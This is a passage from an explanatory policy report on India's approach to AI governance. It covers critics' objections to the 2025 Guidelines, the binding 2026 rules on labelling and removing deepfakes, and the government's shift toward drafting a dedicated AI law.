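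The committee also wanted to spare a young industry from burdensome rules. This makes more sense for a start-up with a handful of employees than for large employers and banks that buy AI systems, or for foreign developers that already have to comply with the EU Act. The committee described telecom, media, pharmaceuticals and manufacturing as technologically mature sectors that were adopting AI rapidly. A law can also treat small companies differently, as the EU does with simpler quality management rules and lower maximum fines. Indian companies that want European customers may have to meet the EU's requirements anyway. The law firm Faegre Drinker noted that the rules may directly cover non-EU companies whose hiring tools assess candidates in the EU.

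The last reason was the lack of data on harm in India. Copying the EU's list of high-risk uses could miss problems specific to India, such as caste discrimination or poor performance in Indian languages. However, the EU did not wait for complete evidence. *Employment*, the European Commission's guidance on workplace AI, justifies classing such systems as high-risk partly on the ground that they "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination". A lack of data is also a reason to collect it, and India could have required companies to keep logs and report serious incidents without adopting the rest of the EU's rules. Voluntary reporting is unlikely to fill the gap in hiring, because rejected applicants can't report a problem with software if they never learn that it sorted their CVs.

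## What did critics and defenders say, and why did the government turn towards a law?

Most critics of the Guidelines objected to how little they require of anyone. The government first said this was intentional. When S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, introduced the document in November 2025, he described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation" (quoted in Sinha, 2025, *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*). Eight months later, he said that the time for separate legislation had probably come.

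### A framework for the summit

Sinha, an editor at the online magazine Tech Policy Press, wrote that the Guidelines gave the government a framework to show at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 but otherwise achieved little. He complained that the committee blamed slow and unpredictable enforcement of existing law but offered regulators no real help with enforcement. In his view, the committee was specific only about deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject, and avoided controversial uses such as facial recognition in public services.

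In September 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had himself linked the framework to the summit. He said the government wanted to present one as the summit approached and hoped to launch it by the end of the month, according to The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025). But he also spoke of more than 3,000 consultations, and the advisory group had started work in 2023, so the summit explains the release date better than the document itself.

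The charge that the Guidelines achieve little was hard to answer in November 2025, because their effect depended on what the government did next. Matthan, one of the drafters, had said that the document only contained recommendations. Since then, the government has set up a coordinating group and the telecom regulator has drafted detailed guidance for its sector, which is more than Sinha expected. But the telecom draft was still out for comment in November 2026.

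### Voluntary commitments in a concentrated market

Malhotra (2025), a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, took the voluntary approach more seriously and asked what it would need to succeed. *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* named a competitive market as the first condition. When customers can switch to a rival, a company that loses their trust also loses their business. But a market study by the Competition Commission of India found that a few large companies dominate several levels of India's AI industry. Malhotra noted that these companies often sign exclusive partnerships and favour their own products.

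Malhotra's other conditions included independent audits under clear rules, a proper way for people to get redress, and mandatory, public incident reporting. The committee had proposed that reporting be voluntary.

Malhotra's most relevant evidence is a 2024 assessment by MIT Technology Review of the voluntary pledges that AI companies had made to the White House. The magazine found progress on watermarking and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but failures on consumer protection and the use of personal data without consent. Companies apparently kept the promises that suited their engineers and neglected those that would have limited their business. Malhotra also cites two Indian cases, the accounting fraud at the software company Satyam and the bank fraud involving the jeweller Nirav Modi. These are weaker evidence, because Satyam was subject to securities law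 and the defrauded bank had a regulator, so they show that supervision can fail too.

The committee's best reply is that it relied on regulators and parliamentary committees to question companies, as well as on customers, and a few dominant firms are easier to watch than hundreds of small ones. Malhotra also credited the Guidelines with not ruling out mandatory duties. But questioning a dominant company achieves little if nobody can compel it to change, and its customers may have no other supplier.

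### Rights and binding duties

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights organisation, made the broadest criticism, in an article that The Wire republished as *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*. IFF had asked the committee to ground AI governance in the Constitution, particularly Articles 14, 19 and 21, which protect equality, free expression and other freedoms, and life and personal liberty. The January draft had briefly mentioned earlier government work on constitutional morality, but the final version mostly uses the language of ethics and policy. IFF worries that a regulator who thinks of a biased system as a failure of responsible innovation may just ask the company to do better, when the system has violated someone's rights.

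The omission did not take away any rights, because the Constitution applies whether or not a policy document mentions it. Courts have already used it against AI-related harms. In July 2026, a bench of the Madras High Court told the police in Tamil Nadu to investigate promptly after someone altered and circulated a woman's images without her consent. The judgment treated this as a matter of privacy and dignity under Article 21, as Nadkarni (2026) reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. But constitutional rights mainly bind the state, so IFF also wants enforceable protection against algorithmic discrimination by private companies. That would help the rejected job applicant in the previous section more than a reference to Article 14 in the Guidelines would.

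IFF's second objection was that the Guidelines set no binding duties for high-risk uses. IFF read "innovation over restraint" as a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are uncertain. That sentence applies only when other considerations are equal, but the advice to regulators in Part 4 comes close to what IFF describes. The government's December assurance about high-risk systems is a weak reply, since the Guidelines contain no restrictions.

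Sector regulators provide a better one. In early June 2026, the Reserve Bank gave banks and other regulated companies until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyber risks from advanced AI. Later that month, according to Nadkarni, it published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI systems bought from outside suppliers. The committee intended regulators who know an industry to use their existing powers in this way. IFF's objection is therefore strongest where no such regulator exists, as in many uses of AI by the state.

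Vaishnaw offered a different defence in October 2025, shortly before the Guidelines came out. He said that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" and that there had to be a technical solution, NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025) reported. At an event before the summit, he contrasted India with countries that believe a law will ensure safety, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. He is right that a statute can't detect a fake video, but that is a reason to use technical measures, which a law can require.

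IFF was also wary of the technical measures. It warned that combining AI with Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, could deepen surveillance and exclude people from services, because some people already lose their food rations when their biometric records don't match. It credited the committee with dropping the January draft's language about marking AI-generated content with identifiers, and with proposing concrete institutions. But it objected that the institutions would lack statutory independence and could not stop a harmful deployment, particularly one by the state.

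### The state's own use of AI

In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) illustrated this problem with a case from Telangana, a state in southern India. The state used a platform called Samagra Vedika to screen families for welfare. The platform wrongly matched a Hyderabad widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Officials accepted the result, and the family lost its subsidised rice. Thousands of other families lost their benefits and, to get them back, had to prove that they were poor enough to qualify.

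Pattanaik wrote that no law required an official to look again. That is probably too strong, because India's food security law requires states to have a system for complaints. But a complaint comes after the family has lost its food, and it is hard to contest a decision that nobody has explained. This case needed a rule requiring an official to check the match, and tell the family about it, before cancelling anything.

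The Guidelines would not have supplied that rule. Their advice on complaints, explanations and training for officials might have helped the widow, but the state would not have had to follow it. IFF proposed stronger safeguards, including public registers of the algorithms used in welfare and policing, a right to deal with a person when using essential services, and an ombudsman or tribunal for harm caused by algorithms. It also pointed out that the right to information law does not always cover such systems. For example, Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition at airports, falls outside the law because a private non-profit company runs it.

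The omission matters more as the state adopts more AI. After the February summit, ministries sent in about 762 suggestions for where and how to use it, according to Nadkarni. In October 2026, Vaishnaw said the government would approve a list of AI suppliers, which could then bid for contracts from individual departments. The list could become a safeguard if the government made testing and human review conditions of joining it. But Vaishnaw's announcement, as reported in The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026), did not cover how departments should use what they buy.

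Pattanaik also objected to the way India makes rules on AI. One ministry issues almost all of them under the IT Act, without a vote in Parliament, so it can withdraw them as easily as it issues them. The short-lived permission requirement of March 2024 is an example. The most important rules the ministry has made this way since then are those on synthetic media.

### The binding rules on synthetic media

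In February 2026, the government amended the 2021 rules for intermediaries to cover AI-generated content, effective 20 February. Pattanaik calls the mandatory labelling of deepfakes India's first binding rule specific to AI. The amendments apply to artificially created or altered audio and visual content that appears real or authentic. They exclude routine editing, changes that improve accessibility, and good-faith educational or design work, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

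The rules have four main requirements:

- **Labels:** Intermediaries must make sure that lawful synthetic content carries a clear label.
- **Metadata:** The content must also carry embedded information that makes it possible to trace where it came from.
- **Platform checks:** Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. Intermediaries must also use technical measures against unlawful AI content.
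- **Faster removal:** Platforms must take down AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it.

In July the government told Parliament that an intermediary that does not comply loses its immunity under section 79 of the IT Act (ANI, *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, 2026). By June the government had also proposed requiring labels that stay visible throughout a video.

These rules would give the schoolteacher from the deepfake example more help than before. Her relatives might see a label, and the metadata might help the police identify the service that made the video. If she got an order from a court or authority, the platform would have to act within hours.

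It is still unclear whether the rules cover the company that generated the video. The rules apply to intermediaries. When a member of Parliament, Manish Tewari, asked whether generative AI services count as intermediaries, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the nature of the service and what it does. In November 2025, the committee had asked the government to settle this question. Without an answer, the company could argue that the rules do not apply to it because it is not an intermediary, though it would then give up any claim to section 79 immunity.

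The rules follow the Guidelines closely in method but depart from them in sequence. The government used an existing statute, addressed a harm that people were already suffering, and required technical measures such as labels and metadata. Vaishnaw had promised such rules before MeitY released the Guidelines, and described them as a combination of law and technology. The committee preferred to begin with voluntary measures and wanted experts to develop standards for authenticating content, but the government went straight to binding duties on deepfakes. That is compatible with the committee's advice to give priority to real and present harm, but it also suggests that the government did not trust voluntary commitments to address harms it considered serious.

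The three-hour limit creates a risk to free speech. A platform loses very little by removing a lawful video but may lose its immunity by leaving up an unlawful one. With so little time to decide, the safe choice is to remove everything an authority flags. The definition adds to the risk because good satire often looks real, and the exclusions that The Pioneer lists do not mention satire. Traceable metadata could also discourage anonymous criticism of politicians if it identified the person who made a video and not just the tool.

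But victims have good reasons to want speed, as a Bombay High Court case showed. In August 2026 the court ordered platforms to remove AI-generated material that falsely linked a cabinet minister, Nitin Gadkari, and his family to wrongdoing over a fuel programme. According to Nadkarni, the court also asked why platforms had no effective way to deal with clearly abusive material unless the victim went to court. A judge had decided what was false before the platforms had to act. The rules would be easier to defend if they gave platforms three hours to act on content that a court had examined and more time for content flagged only by an official.

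Companies can also face threats to their section 79 immunity over products that don't involve AI. In the summer of 2026, MeitY gave WhatsApp three days to explain why its planned usernames should not lead to regulatory action, and asked it to delay the feature in India. Nadkarni noted that this raised questions about whether the government was using the immunity to approve products before launch. The Guidelines advise regulators to avoid mandatory approvals, but MeitY may not need a formal approval procedure if it can threaten a company's immunity.

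### The government's change of position

In September 2025, before the Guidelines were released, Vaishnaw said that the parts needed for citizens' safety could become law over time, while the rest would stay in a framework. After the release, the government took a firmer position against legislation. On 19 December 2025, it told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India did not need a single cross-sector AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). It acknowledged potential harms such as discrimination and exclusion, but repeated the committee's argument about existing law.

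The first reports of a different plan came in late April 2026, when unnamed officials said they expected the new governance group to push for a single legal framework that would apply to every company offering AI tools in India. One official told Aryan that rules already existed for internet companies, but that AI posed "a different set of challenges" and AI companies had to be accountable under Indian law.

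In June the minister, Vaishnaw, told a news agency that India needed a new law because "the world of AI is very different" from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook*, 2026). The Act was nearly as old when the committee decided to rely on it, so its age alone does not explain the change. Later that month, Anshu (2026) reported in the Hindi edition of Business Standard that the government planned a risk framework and might introduce a bill before the end of the year. The framework was meant to give the central government legal power to hold someone accountable when an AI service broke the rules.

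Krishnan gave a fuller explanation on 3 July. He said that existing law had been adequate for the first concerns about AI, which the government had handled by making new rules under it, but that India might need a new law as the technology developed and new threats emerged (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). The committee had left room for a change of position by tying its advice to the risks it saw in 2025. Krishnan gave no date for a bill, but on 9 July he said that the ministry would start consulting interested groups and drafting.

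On 8 October, Vaishnaw said the time had come for a regulatory framework and that MeitY would publish a consultation paper within a month. It would focus on safety and also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and other harm to users, and worker training. He was particularly concerned that people could no longer easily tell deepfakes from genuine content. He still held that law alone could not regulate AI, and said the industry "has to take the primary responsibility", according to The New Indian Express.

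On 23 October he went further and said that AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law, as Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported. He added that AI had to remain under human control and that human safety had to come first, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026). He also called on the countries with the most advanced AI industries to agree on common principles for evaluating the technology. He did not say why the risks had crossed the threshold. The consultation paper was now due in the "coming weeks".

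These statements addressed only some of the critics' objections. A law would meet Pattanaik's objection that Parliament had never voted on India's AI rules, and it could make voluntary commitments binding. But the topics Vaishnaw listed on 8 October were mostly harms caused by companies and their users. They did not include constitutional rights or the state's own use of AI, so a law limited to them would not help the widow in Hyderabad.

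The month Vaishnaw had allowed for the consultation paper ended in early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was still not out and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. By then, the government had said India needed a law to address AI's risks but had not published a proposal for one.
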